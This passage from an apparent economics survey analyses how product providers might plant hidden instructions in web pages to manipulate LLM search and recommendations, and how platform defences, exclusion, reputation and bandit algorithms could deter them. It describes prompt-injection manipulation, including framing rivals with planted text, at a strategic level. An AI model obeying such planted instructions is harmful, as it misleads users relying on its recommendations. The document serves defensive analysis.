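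In the model, platform defences that make attacks fail more often can make providers more tempted to attack. Suppose that stronger attacks cost disproportionately more, with c = 0.1p², and that δ is 0.5 and β is 0.4. With p = 0.9, a provider that attacks gains 0.369 in the first round and loses 0.324, in today's terms, from the conflict that follows, for a net gain of 0.045. With p = 0.5, it gains 0.225 and loses 0.100, for a net gain of 0.125.

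The weaker attack is more tempting because better defences reduce the punishment for attacking proportionally more than the gain. A lone attack's expected gain before costs is proportional to p. The damage from mutual manipulation is proportional to p², since the market shrinks only if both attacks succeed, and in this example the cost of attacking is also proportional to p². Under grim trigger, the minimum δ at which providers refrain from attacking rises from 0.53 at p = 0.9 to 0.69 at p = 0.5. Two providers with a δ of 0.6 would therefore refrain from strong attacks but not from weak ones.

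Hu also considers attackers who can choose any p up to a cap set by the platform's defences. In the example, the gain from attacking is largest at p = 0.5, so lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.5 achieves nothing. Hu calls this a "futile defense region". A cap below 0.5 reduces the gain, but at p = 0.1 it is still 0.045, the same as at p = 0.9. No cap above zero restores cooperation here, because the weakest attacks cost almost nothing. If every attack cost 0.1 regardless of its strength, attacking would be profitable only when p was above 0.67, and a cap below that would stop both providers from attacking.

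The futile region depends on the questionable assumption that a provider's rival retaliates against a weak attack with equally weak attacks forever. The rival has no reason to hold back. If each provider chose its own attack strength, Hu's payoffs for unequal attackers imply that in this example both would attack as strongly as the cap allowed. Lowering the cap from 0.9 to 0.5 would then be harmful, not just futile, because the gain from defecting would rise from 0.045 to 0.125.

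The paradox concerns only whether providers refrain from attacking. If they attack anyway, users are better off when the attacks fail, so platforms still have reason to block them. When both providers attack, at least one succeeds in 99% of rounds at p = 0.9 but in 75% at p = 0.5. The paradox also assumes that a failed attack has no consequences beyond its cost and the rival's response. Hu recommends penalising attackers whether or not they succeed, which would make weak attacks less attractive.

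### When the providers are unequal

Cooperation between unequal providers depends on the one more tempted to attack. Hu shows that this is the provider with the higher success rate, lower cost or lower δ, if the two are otherwise alike.

Differences in skill can rule out cooperation. Suppose that A's attacks succeed 90% of the time and B's only 50%, with c and β as in the first example. B's grim-trigger threshold is 0.34, but A's is 1.04, so no amount of patience would make A cooperate. A earns about 0.515 per round from permanent mutual manipulation, slightly more than the 0.5 it gets from cooperating. B's retaliation therefore doesn't deter A, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for A.

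Economists have found much the same among firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that a low-cost firm is hard to discipline because a high-cost rival cannot hurt it much in a price war.

Hu proposes that platforms scrutinize larger providers more strictly, along with known manipulators, but smaller providers may be more tempted to manipulate. In the basic cartel model of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with market share s keeps colluding only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, so a firm with a tenth of the market needs a δ of at least 0.9. A small firm can take more sales by undercutting the others and has less to lose if the cartel collapses. Ivaldi and colleagues caution that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which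 may matter more than size itself.

### More than two providers

A search for cameras usually turns up more than two sellers. Hu extends the model to N providers, M of whom attack, and concludes that once many are attacking, additional attackers make cooperation easier to sustain, because attackers share the market and each gains less. Martinez likewise reports that the gains from optimising pages for LLMs shrink as more pages are optimised.

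But the conclusion does not follow, because it concerns M providers who all attack together. Cooperation breaks down as soon as one provider can gain by attacking alone, whatever it would earn as one of many attackers. Expecting others to attack also makes refraining less attractive. Among ten providers with p = 0.9 and c = 0.05, one that expects four rivals to attack earns almost nothing by refraining and about 0.15 by attacking.

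The printed formulas for N providers also wrongly give every attacker the share of a successful attacker, even when its attack failed. For two providers in the first example, they put the payoff from mutual manipulation at 0.30, but the two-provider model gives 0.21.

The error is easy to correct, although the resulting figures are not in Hu's paper. If the market shrinks to β only when all N attacks succeed, its average value under mutual manipulation is 1 − (1 − β)pᴺ. Each provider can expect an equal share of that, so

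Q = (1 − (1 − β)pᴺ)/N − c.

A provider that attacks alone earns T = p + (1 − p)/N − c, and each provider earns R = 1/N when all cooperate. For N = 2, these are the original payoffs. The results below use p = 0.9, c = 0.05 and β = 0.4.

| Providers | Gain from attacking alone (T − R) | Loss in each later round (R − Q) | Grim-trigger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
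| 10 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

With more rivals, a lone attacker has more sales to take and a smaller share of its own to lose. For the listing with a 1% daily chance of becoming worthless, the time rivals have to react falls from 54 days with two providers to 21 with four and eight with ten. The calculation does not apply to 20 providers, because an equal share of the market would then be worth no more than the cost of an attack. Everyone would lose money under permanent mutual manipulation, so the threat of it would no longer be credible.

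The direction of the result does not depend on the assumption that the market shrinks only if all attacks succeed. If two successes were enough to shrink it, the threshold with four providers would be 0.76, still well above 0.58. The direction also agrees with the cartel literature, where Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n identical firms that compete on price. The corrected formula gives the same threshold if attacks are free, attacks always succeed, and universal manipulation destroys the market.

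The model also assumes a fixed set of providers, so it leaves out the difficulty that new ones create. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that face a probability μ in each future round that an outsider enters and competes away their profits. The threshold becomes 1/(2 − μ), which is 0.5 without entry and 0.67 when μ is 0.5. They conclude that firms cannot sustain collusion without barriers to entry. Almost anyone can publish a web page, so established sellers may see little point in holding back from manipulation if newcomers will soon compete away the benefit.

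### What rivals can observe

The thresholds also assume that each provider sees at the end of every round whether the other attacked. Hu acknowledges that real providers usually see only rankings, citations, traffic and changes in the LLM's answers. Hu treats perfect observation as the best case for cooperation, because noisy signals would make attacks harder to deter. That is a reasonable defence of the model's pessimistic results, but it also means a δ of 0.58 would not be enough in practice.

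The signals are very noisy. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared answers to identical prompts sent to four AI search engines up to ten times in quick succession. It measured the overlap between two answers as the number of brands in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.33 for sporting goods and 0.46 to 0.48 for consumer electronics and telecommunications. At 0.33, two answers that each name four brands have only two in common. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found similar instability in the websites that answers cite, with overlaps of about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.4 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity.

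A camera seller that drops out of one answer therefore has little evidence that a rival attacked. It can repeat the query, and Martinez considers seven or eight repetitions a reasonable starting point. The repetitions may show that the seller is losing recommendations, but not whether a rival manipulated the LLM, improved its own page or benefited from a change in the search engine. The seller can also look for hidden text in the source code of its rivals' pages, but it would miss instructions planted on other sites.

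### A game without the platform

The platform is not a player in Hu's model. Its defences affect p, c and β, but it never decides whom to punish. The only punishment is more manipulation, which harms users. Under grim trigger in the first example, a single attack starts a permanent conflict in which at least one attack succeeds in 99% of rounds and the market loses almost half its value. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, but with signals this noisy, providers would sometimes start the conflict by mistake.

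One of Hu's suggestions, designing LLM search engines so that mutual manipulation severely degrades their output, would make this worse. The aim is to lower β, which makes cooperation easier. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0 would lower the threshold from 0.58 to 0.47. But the platform would be deterring providers by threatening to give its own users bad answers.

The paper's conclusion offers a better reading, in which the platform lowers the payoff from mutual manipulation by demoting or removing the pages involved. This punishes the offenders and can improve the answers, but it makes the platform a player in the game.

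In Hu's interpretation, detecting manipulative content and separating web text from instructions lower p, while rate limits and escalating reviews raise c. For two providers with a δ of 0.5, c would have to rise from 0.05 to about 0.10 for grim trigger to work, which gives a platform a rough target.

Hu also recommends reputation systems and lasting audit records, arguing that they raise δ. The model gives this recommendation less support because the only records it contains are the two providers' memories of each other. A record that led to fewer future selections for an offender would mainly reduce what it earns after an attack, and would do so even if δ stayed the same.

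*Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) models the platform as a player in a repeated game. A supplier sees the platform's current defence and rewrites its pages to win citations. The platform compares the pages before and after the rewrite, infers what the supplier is doing and adjusts its defence. In a five-round simulation of online shopping, the platform's defence was a standard warning to the LLM about manipulation. Page quality and answer usefulness both fell below their levels without manipulation, as the rewrites accumulated unsupported claims.

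A platform may also have good reason to penalise manipulation lightly. If useful pages tend to be the manipulative ones, penalties also remove useful content from the answers. Xu and colleagues show that, in a simplified version of their game, the platform's best penalty shrinks as the correlation between usefulness and manipulation grows, and falls to zero beyond a certain point. They propose that platforms also reward rewrites that make verifiable facts more prominent, so that a supplier can gain citations without manipulating. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) adds a record of what providers have delivered and uses it to reallocate their later opportunities.

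## When exclusion by the platform deters manipulation

Whether the threat of exclusion deters manipulation depends on what a provider would lose and how easily it could start again. No rival has to retaliate, so the deterrent effect can be calculated for a single provider.

### How large a gain exclusion can deter

Suppose that a provider earns an honest profit of π a day through the platform and that manipulation would add g a day. On each day of manipulation, the platform detects it with probability d and excludes the provider for ever. The condition that follows is a simple calculation, not a published result. A day of manipulation brings in g, but with probability d it costs the provider all its later profit, which is worth δπ/(1 − δ) today. Honesty therefore pays if

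g ≤ πδd/(1 − δ).

The same condition applies to a provider that plans to manipulate every day until the platform catches it, because it faces the same choice each day.

If π = 100, δ = 0.999 and d = 0.01, the provider's future profit is worth 99,900. Each day of manipulation carries a 1% chance of losing it, an expected loss of 999. Exclusion therefore deters gains of up to 999 a day, about ten times the honest profit, even though detection takes 100 days on average.

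Now suppose that the offender can return at once under a new name, at a cost of e, and sell as much as before. Detection then costs it e instead of its whole future, and honesty pays only if

g ≤ δde.

With e = 25, the limit falls from 999 a day to about 0.25. The condition no longer depends on honest profit, so a thriving business is no more trustworthy than a struggling one. Better detection cannot make up for cheap new names, because even a platform that caught every offender on the first day would deter only gains of up to 25. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) derives the equivalent rule for sellers whose cheating is always discovered: a new name must cost more than the gain from cheating divided by δ.

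The threat of exclusion is weaker when a listing is short-lived, even if excluded providers can never return. If the listing has a 90% chance of surviving each day, δ falls to about 0.9 and the limit under permanent exclusion falls from 999 to about 9.

*Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) names four factors that determine how well reputation works: how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, how much the seller values future dealings, and how strongly demand responds to reputation. The condition above accounts for the speed of learning through d and the value of future dealings through δ. The response of demand matters when the platform demotes offenders instead of excluding them. A demotion that halves a provider's profit deters manipulation only if the provider would gain less than about 500 a day from it, half the limit under exclusion.

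Exclusion may not deter a provider that can make a large gain all at once. A tool that handles users' passwords could steal them in an afternoon, and its provider would not need any further sales. Even if detection were certain, exclusion would cost the provider in the example 99,900, so it could not deter a theft worth more than that. For the listing with a 90% daily chance of survival, the threshold is about 900. A platform has to limit what tools can reach, or rely on the law, to prevent this kind of manipulation.

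### Making a new name expensive

In the example, a new name has to cost about 5,000, or 50 days' honest profit, to deter a gain of 50 a day. A platform can impose that cost by making newcomers wait, charging them, or checking who they are.

A waiting period for new listings is the simplest way to make exclusion deter manipulation. If the platform did not select new listings for their first 52 days, an excluded provider that came back under a new listing would lose just enough profit to make a gain of 50 a day from manipulation unattractive. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, and users would miss out on their good offers.

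*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that this drawback is hard to avoid. In its model, strangers meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and everyone can see the full record of every name. Newcomers replace a fraction α of the players each round. If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly complete cooperation by punishing only those who misbehaved in the last round. If anyone can take a new name for free, this no longer works, because a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

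Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects, just often enough that nobody wants to start again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online trading of cards for the game Magic, where a trader without a reputation has to send their card first.

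The dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The loss is 0.5% if players stay for 100 rounds on average and 5% if they stay for ten. Waiting periods therefore reduce payoffs only slightly where providers last for years, but much more where they leave quickly. A listing with a 90% daily chance of survival would have a 0.4% chance of outliving a 52-day wait, so hardly any honest provider would bother to join.

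A gentler rule would be to distrust newcomers only after someone has misbehaved. This works if nobody ever makes a mistake, but in a large population someone errs or misbehaves in almost every round, so newcomers would nearly always be distrusted. Friedman and Resnick prove that once mistakes occur, no equilibrium in a large population does substantially better than making all newcomers accept worse treatment at first.

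Entry fees avoid the waste of a waiting period because someone receives the money, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider players who stay for ten rounds on average, some of them so rich that money matters to them only a hundredth as much as to the others. A player gains 1 by defecting once. The fee must be at least 100 to deter the rich players, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from the whole game and would stay away. A tool store has the same problem if it wants to attract both large companies and hobbyists.

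A deposit that the platform returns to honest providers is cheaper for them than a fee. The provider in the example would need to deposit about 5,000. Borrowing this at 10% a year would cost it 500 a year, or about 1.4 a day out of a profit of 100. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote and prefer fees, because deposits require an authority to decide when a player forfeits one, and internet users often distrust such an authority. An LLM platform already makes such decisions when it removes a listing. But if it kept the forfeited money, it would profit from finding violations, including doubtful ones.

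Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the unread letter inside. Players can also use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so in equilibrium nobody does. The scheme restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees, and without revealing who anyone is.

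The guarantee depends on how well the platform checks identity. Companies are harder to limit to one identity than people, since one person can own several companies. If a second verified identity costs 1,000, perhaps for registering a company and paying somebody to front it, the check in the example deters gains of up to about 10 a day. That is 40 times the limit when a new name costs 25, but still far below 999.

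### Profits that honesty protects

Exclusion also fails to deter manipulation if honest providers earn no profit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed this for firms that promise high quality when buyers cannot check it before they pay. They assumed that all buyers hear at once about any firm that cheats and never buy high-quality goods from it again. Even so, a firm that sells at cost always cheats, because it has no future profit to lose. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium above the cost of producing high quality, which Klein and Leffler call a kind of "protection money".

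Under the exclusion condition with δ = 0.999 and d = 0.01, exclusion deters a provider that could gain 50 a day by manipulating only if its honest margin is at least 5 a day. An assistant that always chose the cheapest adequate offer could push margins below this level, leaving providers little reason to fear exclusion.

High margins attract new firms, and competition would normally drive those margins down. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms cannot compete by cutting prices, because buyers know that a firm whose price is too low will cheat. They compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm closes, such as a sign with its name or an advertising campaign. Once this spending has used up the profits, it works like collateral, because a firm that cheats can no longer earn the money back.

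A software tool offers less such collateral. Its provider can republish the same code under a new name, so exclusion destroys only the value of the old name. That value may be small if the LLM chooses by description and users never learn which tool it called. Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a firm that cheats cannot return to the same industry under a new name, and their argument requires this.

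Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium must be. If a product costs c to make well and c₀ to make at the lowest quality that buyers can recognise or the law allows, its price must be

c + r(c − c₀),

where r is the interest rate over the time that buyers take to discover the quality. Suppose that a good camera costs 100 to make and a bad one 60. If buyers find out after one month and interest is 1% a month, the premium is 0.40. If they need 20 months, it is about 8.80.

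Newcomers in this model must sell good cameras at the price of bad ones until buyers learn their quality. If newcomers could charge more, makers of bad cameras would enter, sell for one period and leave. In the one-month case, a newcomer loses 40 on its first camera and then earns 0.40 a month forever, a 1% monthly return on that loss. The premium that keeps established sellers honest therefore also compensates them for the loss they took as newcomers.

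Shapiro also found that a higher minimum standard lowers the premium, because cheats save less. If the worst camera on the market cost 80 to make, the premium would halve. Filters that block the crudest manipulation should similarly reduce the margin that honest providers on a platform need, because they lower g. But Shapiro points out that minimum standards also remove cheap products that some buyers prefer.

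### Buying a good name and ruining a rival's

If a new name is expensive, an excluded provider may buy an old one with a good record. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name. When customers cannot see that a name has been sold, there is always a market for names, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001) presents a later version of the model, in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better firms still cannot distinguish themselves by the names they buy.

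In the exclusion example, a listing that earns 100 a day is worth 100,000 to an honest buyer. A buyer who could gain another 2,000 a day through manipulation would value it at about 191,000, even though they would expect the platform to catch them after about 100 days. The manipulator would therefore probably bid more. In general, a manipulator outbids an honest buyer exactly when the gain from manipulation is too large for exclusion to deter.

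A platform could require providers to report a change of owner, and could then reset their record. Disclosure alone may not be enough, because Hakenes and Peitz (2004) find that customers who see a change of owner can rationally keep trusting the name, so a reputation can still be sold. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, reaches the same conclusion but is more hopeful about the buyers, since competent firms can separate themselves from the rest when sales are visible.

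Resetting the record also has a drawback, because a provider that plans to leave the market has little reason to stay honest unless it can sell its good name. It is unclear how much this matters. Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve the quality sold and could make it worse. In the model of *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (2008), good firms are more likely than others to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but this trade lowers what a reputation earns them while they are working.

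Sellers could also use exclusion against their rivals. Nestaas and colleagues showed that text on one website can promote a product on another. If a platform punished whoever such text promoted, a camera seller could plant crude instructions in favour of its competitor and wait for the platform to find them. Suppose two sellers each earn 100 a day, and if one is excluded, the other takes over its sales. Getting the rival permanently excluded is then worth 99,900, and planting the text costs almost nothing.

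Framing a competitor is most profitable where exclusion works best, because the victim cannot easily return under a new name. If it could return the next day for 25, the provider that framed it would gain very little. Any measure that makes new names more expensive therefore also makes framing more profitable. A platform could avoid the problem by punishing providers only for text on their own pages, but offenders would then plant their instructions elsewhere. It could also remove planted text without punishing anybody, which would protect users but would not deter manipulation.

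Wrongful exclusions weaken deterrence even when nobody intends them. If the honest provider in the example has a 0.1% chance of exclusion each day, it lasts 1,000 days on average. This halves the value of its future on the platform, and it can lose the remaining half even if it stays honest. The largest gain from manipulation that the threat of exclusion can deter falls from 999 a day to about 450.

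Milder penalties reduce the loss to providers punished by mistake. In Cabral's model of products that sometimes break by chance, the best penalty is the shortest one that still deters cheating. In the example, a 52-day suspension would be enough to deter manipulation that gains a provider 50 a day, and a provider suspended by mistake would lose about 5,000 instead of 99,900. The suspension works only if the offender cannot get a new name for less than it would lose by being suspended.

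### Platforms that learn from results

The conditions so far treat detection as a fixed probability. A platform could instead infer manipulation from results, by checking whether people are as satisfied with an offer as its listing led them to expect. It would not need to read the listing or judge the provider's intentions.

Computer scientists study this kind of learning with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. An algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs it does not know. It has to balance trying unfamiliar arms with choosing those that have done well. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not always making the best choice. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A common algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), always picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, which is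 the arm's average payoff so far plus an allowance that shrinks as the arm is tried more often.

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, let the arms behave strategically. The platform first announces its algorithm. Each provider then writes a description, which fixes the probability s that users click on its item. The item's value to users who click, μ, lies between 0 and 1, and the provider cannot change it. In each round the platform shows one item. If a user clicks, the provider earns 1 and the platform sees a noisy measure of μ. The provider wants as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on good items, but also wants the click rate to match the item's value. One version of its payoff is

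sμ − λ(s − μ)²,

where λ is the weight on the mismatch. This is largest when s = (1 + 1/(2λ))μ. With λ = 5, the platform would like an item worth 0.8 to have a click rate of 0.88, so it welcomes a little salesmanship.

On an LLM platform, s could be the chance that the LLM recommends a listing once the listing is in its context, and μ could be how well the recommendation serves users. A hidden instruction raises s without changing μ.

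A platform that ignores incentives can be manipulated even if it knows everything about the items. Suppose that the best item is worth 0.8 and the second best 0.7, and that the platform always shows the best one. Its provider then has no reason not to exaggerate fully, so it sets s to 1, which lowers the platform's payoff from 0.67 to 0.60 in every round. The platform might instead show whichever item gives it the highest payoff after accounting for exaggeration. This fails too, because the second-best item offers the platform at most 0.51, so the best item's provider can still exaggerate fully and be chosen. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under both rules regret generally grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even in the platform's best equilibrium.

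Their algorithm, UCB-S, adds a threat of elimination:

1. Among the providers still in the running, the platform shows the one with the highest optimistic estimate of μ.
2. It records whether the user clicked and, if so, how good the item was.
3. It calculates a range of plausible values for that provider's s and another for its μ.
4. If no plausible s matches the click rate that the platform wants for any plausible μ, it eliminates the provider for ever.
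5. If it has eliminated everyone, it chooses at random among all of them for the remaining rounds.

The ranges are wide enough that the platform almost never eliminates a provider with exactly the desired click rate. Over T rounds, the probability of doing so is at most 1/T². But wide ranges also slow detection. With 50,000 rounds and λ = 5, a provider whose item is worth 0.7 and whose click rate is 1 would typically survive about 1,800 showings. A tool shown ten times a day would take half a year to reach that number.

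Kleine Buening and colleagues show that an equilibrium always exists under UCB-S and that, in every equilibrium, the best providers stay close to the desired click rate. With K providers, their deviation is at most of the order of √(K log T/T), so it shrinks as the number of rounds, T, grows. Worse providers may exaggerate more, roughly in proportion to how far their items fall short of the best. They can expect few showings anyway, so they have less to lose, and the platform has less data with which to catch them. Both π and d in the exclusion condition are therefore low for these providers.

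Under UCB-S, the platform's regret is at most of the order of √(KT log T) in every equilibrium. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √(KT), so UCB-S is close to the best possible. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth when there are 100 times as many rounds.

Another simulation had four providers with items worth 0.75, 0.725, 0.7 and 0.675. All started with a click rate of 1 and adjusted it after each of 20 periods of 50,000 rounds, in whichever direction was expected to bring more clicks. Under ordinary UCB, all four stayed close to 1 and the platform's regret remained high. Under UCB-S, the best provider moved close to its desired rate. The worse a provider's item was, the further the provider ended up from its desired rate. At first UCB-S did worse than ordinary UCB, because it eliminated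 every provider and then chose at random. As the providers adapted, its regret fell well below that of ordinary UCB. The providers did not have to work out an equilibrium, which makes the result more relevant to real sellers.

However, the same four providers returned in every period with their records cleared, and no new ones could join. In a market with re-entry, an optimistic algorithm would reward new names because it tries every unfamiliar arm. Against a best rival worth 0.75, an item worth 0.3 would be shown roughly 100 times in 50,000 rounds before its poor results pushed it aside, and each new name would bring about 100 more showings. Making newcomers earn trust would remove this reward but slow the search for good items. The method also works only when the harm shows up in the results, so a tool that gives a correct weather forecast while copying the user's passwords would still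 get a high μ.

### Duplicate listings and collusion

A provider can also register under several names before the platform eliminates it. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, study providers that can register unlimited copies of an item. The standard algorithm UCB1 tries each copy separately, so more copies mean more selections. Shin and colleagues prove that every provider gains by adding copies, whatever the others do and however good or bad its items are. The platform then spends its time testing duplicates, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

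In their remedy, the algorithm first picks a provider, based on the combined results of all the provider's items, and then picks one of those items, so copies compete only with each other. Shin and colleagues prove that no provider can gain from copies under this rule, and that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if each provider registers just its best item.

In the paper's simulation, five providers had one item each, with success rates from 0.5 to 0.9. Under UCB1, the worst provider's revenue rose almost in proportion to the number of copies it registered, whereas under the two-step rule it did not change. The two-step rule did badly when all providers, including the best, registered many copies anyway, because it could no longer find the best item among the best provider's duplicates. A more robust version, which tests a random sample of each provider's items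 and explores providers for longer, solved this problem but learned more slowly when there were few copies.

Both versions assume that the platform knows who owns each listing. Shin and colleagues consider this realistic because registering a provider requires something like a bank account or a social security number. If identities are easy to create, one provider can pose as 1,000 providers, and the two-step rule treats them like 1,000 separate items.

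Providers with separate owners can also cooperate against the platform. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers arms that receive a private payoff whenever the platform selects them and decide how much of it to pass on. A seller might pass it on through discounts or better service. Suppose one arm receives 1 each time it is selected and the other receives 0.8. If they compete, the first passes on slightly more than 0.8, is selected nearly every round and keeps about 0.2, while the second gets nothing. If both pass on nothing, they are equally good for the platform, so the algorithm selects them equally often. The first then earns 0.5 a round on average and the second 0.4, so both are better off than if they competed, and the platform gets nothing.

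The arms can act as a cartel against the platform, withholding payoffs from it, and can sustain this by reciprocity. As soon as the algorithm favours one arm, the other can start passing on its full payoff to win selections back. The arms only need to see which arm the platform selects, not what the others pass on. Braverman and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with low regret against arbitrary payoffs, there are cases in which such collusion is an approximate equilibrium and the platform's average revenue falls towards zero. This result does not show that collusion will happen, since the same algorithm may also have equilibria that are better for the platform.

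Exclusion can help here too. Braverman and colleagues propose that the platform first ask all arms for their average payoff, with a payment scheme that rewards accurate answers. The platform then selects the best arm in every remaining round and requires it to pass on the second-best arm's average payoff. If the arm ever passes on less, the platform stops selecting it. In the example, the platform would receive about 0.8 a round, and no mechanism can guarantee more than the value of the second-best arm. But the platform learns the payoffs only at the start, so the scheme fails if they change later. The scheme also requires that an arm can pass on more than it received in a given round. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) studies the case where arms cannot do this.

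The outlook is better if manipulation is costly. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a study by Feng, Parkes and Xu of arms that can distort their observed payoffs only within a fixed budget. Shin and colleagues report the study's finding that popular bandit algorithms withstand such manipulation without any special design. A budget is a reasonable assumption for fake purchases or paid reviews, which cost money each time, but less so for hidden text, which costs nothing more once written.

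## Experiments on repeated dilemmas and reputation

Theory does not settle which equilibrium the players of a repeated game will reach, so researchers run experiments in which they set the payoffs and the chance of another round, then count how often players cooperate. The players in the first well-known experiments were computer programs. Later experiments used students playing for money and, more recently, LLMs.

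### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that moved at random. The program with the highest average payoff won. The payoffs T, R, Q and S were 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same as for the camera sellers.

Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. All matches had the same length, so a program could exploit the known last round. For the second tournament, which had 63 entries, Axelrod announced only that each move had a 0.35% chance of ending the match. Tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the earlier programs. *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes that many of the new programs would have done much better than tit for tat in the first tournament.

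Tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won because it usually earned 3 points a round with cooperative programs and lost few points to the others. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its opponent, and it was simple.

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the original programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repetitions, and a more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The field suited tit for tat, since many entrants had designed their programs to work well with it, and programs cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, most of the top places went to strategies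 trained by machine learning, which cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, ahead of all the other original entries.

Mistakes also hurt tit for tat. Knight and colleagues reran the original field with a 1% chance that any move would be flipped. Cooperation fell to 65%, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat. If sellers A and B both play tit for tat and A manipulates by mistake, B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates for that, and they take turns earning 5 and 0. A further mistake may restore cooperation or leave both manipulating. In the long run, they spend equal time in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25 a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are. Borufsen's program has rules for breaking out of such cycles. Providers who inferred manipulation from a drop in recommendations would need similar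 rules.

### How people respond to the threshold

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested whether people cooperate when δ is above the threshold δ*. They had 266 students at New York University play prisoner's dilemmas for money. After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue. The chance of another round, which serves as δ, was 0.5 in some sessions and 0.75 in others. T was 50 points, Q was 25, S was 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. When a game ended, the students began another with new partners, and each played between 23 and 77 games.

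The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all games. It also gives δ* and a stricter threshold, explained below.

| R | δ* | Stricter threshold | Cooperation, δ = 0.5 | Cooperation, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

Students needed experience to respond to these differences. In the first round of their first game, between 34% and 57% cooperated, with no clear relation to δ. Where δ was below δ*, first-round cooperation then fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% late in the session.

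A δ above δ* did not guarantee cooperation. With R = 40 and δ = 0.5, students could have sustained it, but only 19% even tried. A student who cooperates risks earning S in the first round if the other defects, and δ* ignores that risk. The stricter threshold takes it into account. Suppose a player thinks that the other is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always. Playing grim trigger is then at least as good as always defecting if

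δ ≥ 1 − (R − Q)/(T − S).

Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when this holds. Where δ was above δ* but below the stricter threshold, first-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% as the students gained experience. Where δ was above both thresholds, it rose from 47% to 71%, although it ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions.

For the camera sellers, the stricter threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5. If a listing has a 1% chance each day of becoming worthless, a rival would have to react to manipulation within 50 days instead of 68. Reacting that quickly may still not be enough, since the students reached consistently high cooperation only when R was 48 and δ was 0.75, well above both thresholds.

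Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the data from many such experiments. Cooperation was again more likely where it could be an equilibrium, but being a possible equilibrium was not enough to produce it. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in games with a random end than in games with a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length, as the theory predicts.

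### What strangers need to know about each other

These students kept the same partner throughout a game, whereas an LLM may compare a provider with different rivals on every request. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, studied people whose partners change. They put 160 students at Purdue University into groups of four and randomly paired each group's members every round, with a 95% chance of another round. The payoffs T, R, Q and S were 30, 25, 10 and 5. In theory, contagion could sustain cooperation at any δ above 0.44.

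When players saw only their current partner's move, not who the partner was, they cooperated 59.5% of the time. When they saw every move in the group but not who had made it, they cooperated 58.6% of the time. Cooperation rose to 81.5% when each move carried an identification number. A camera seller who learns that someone in its market is manipulating the LLM, but not who, is in the same position as the players who saw every move without identification numbers.

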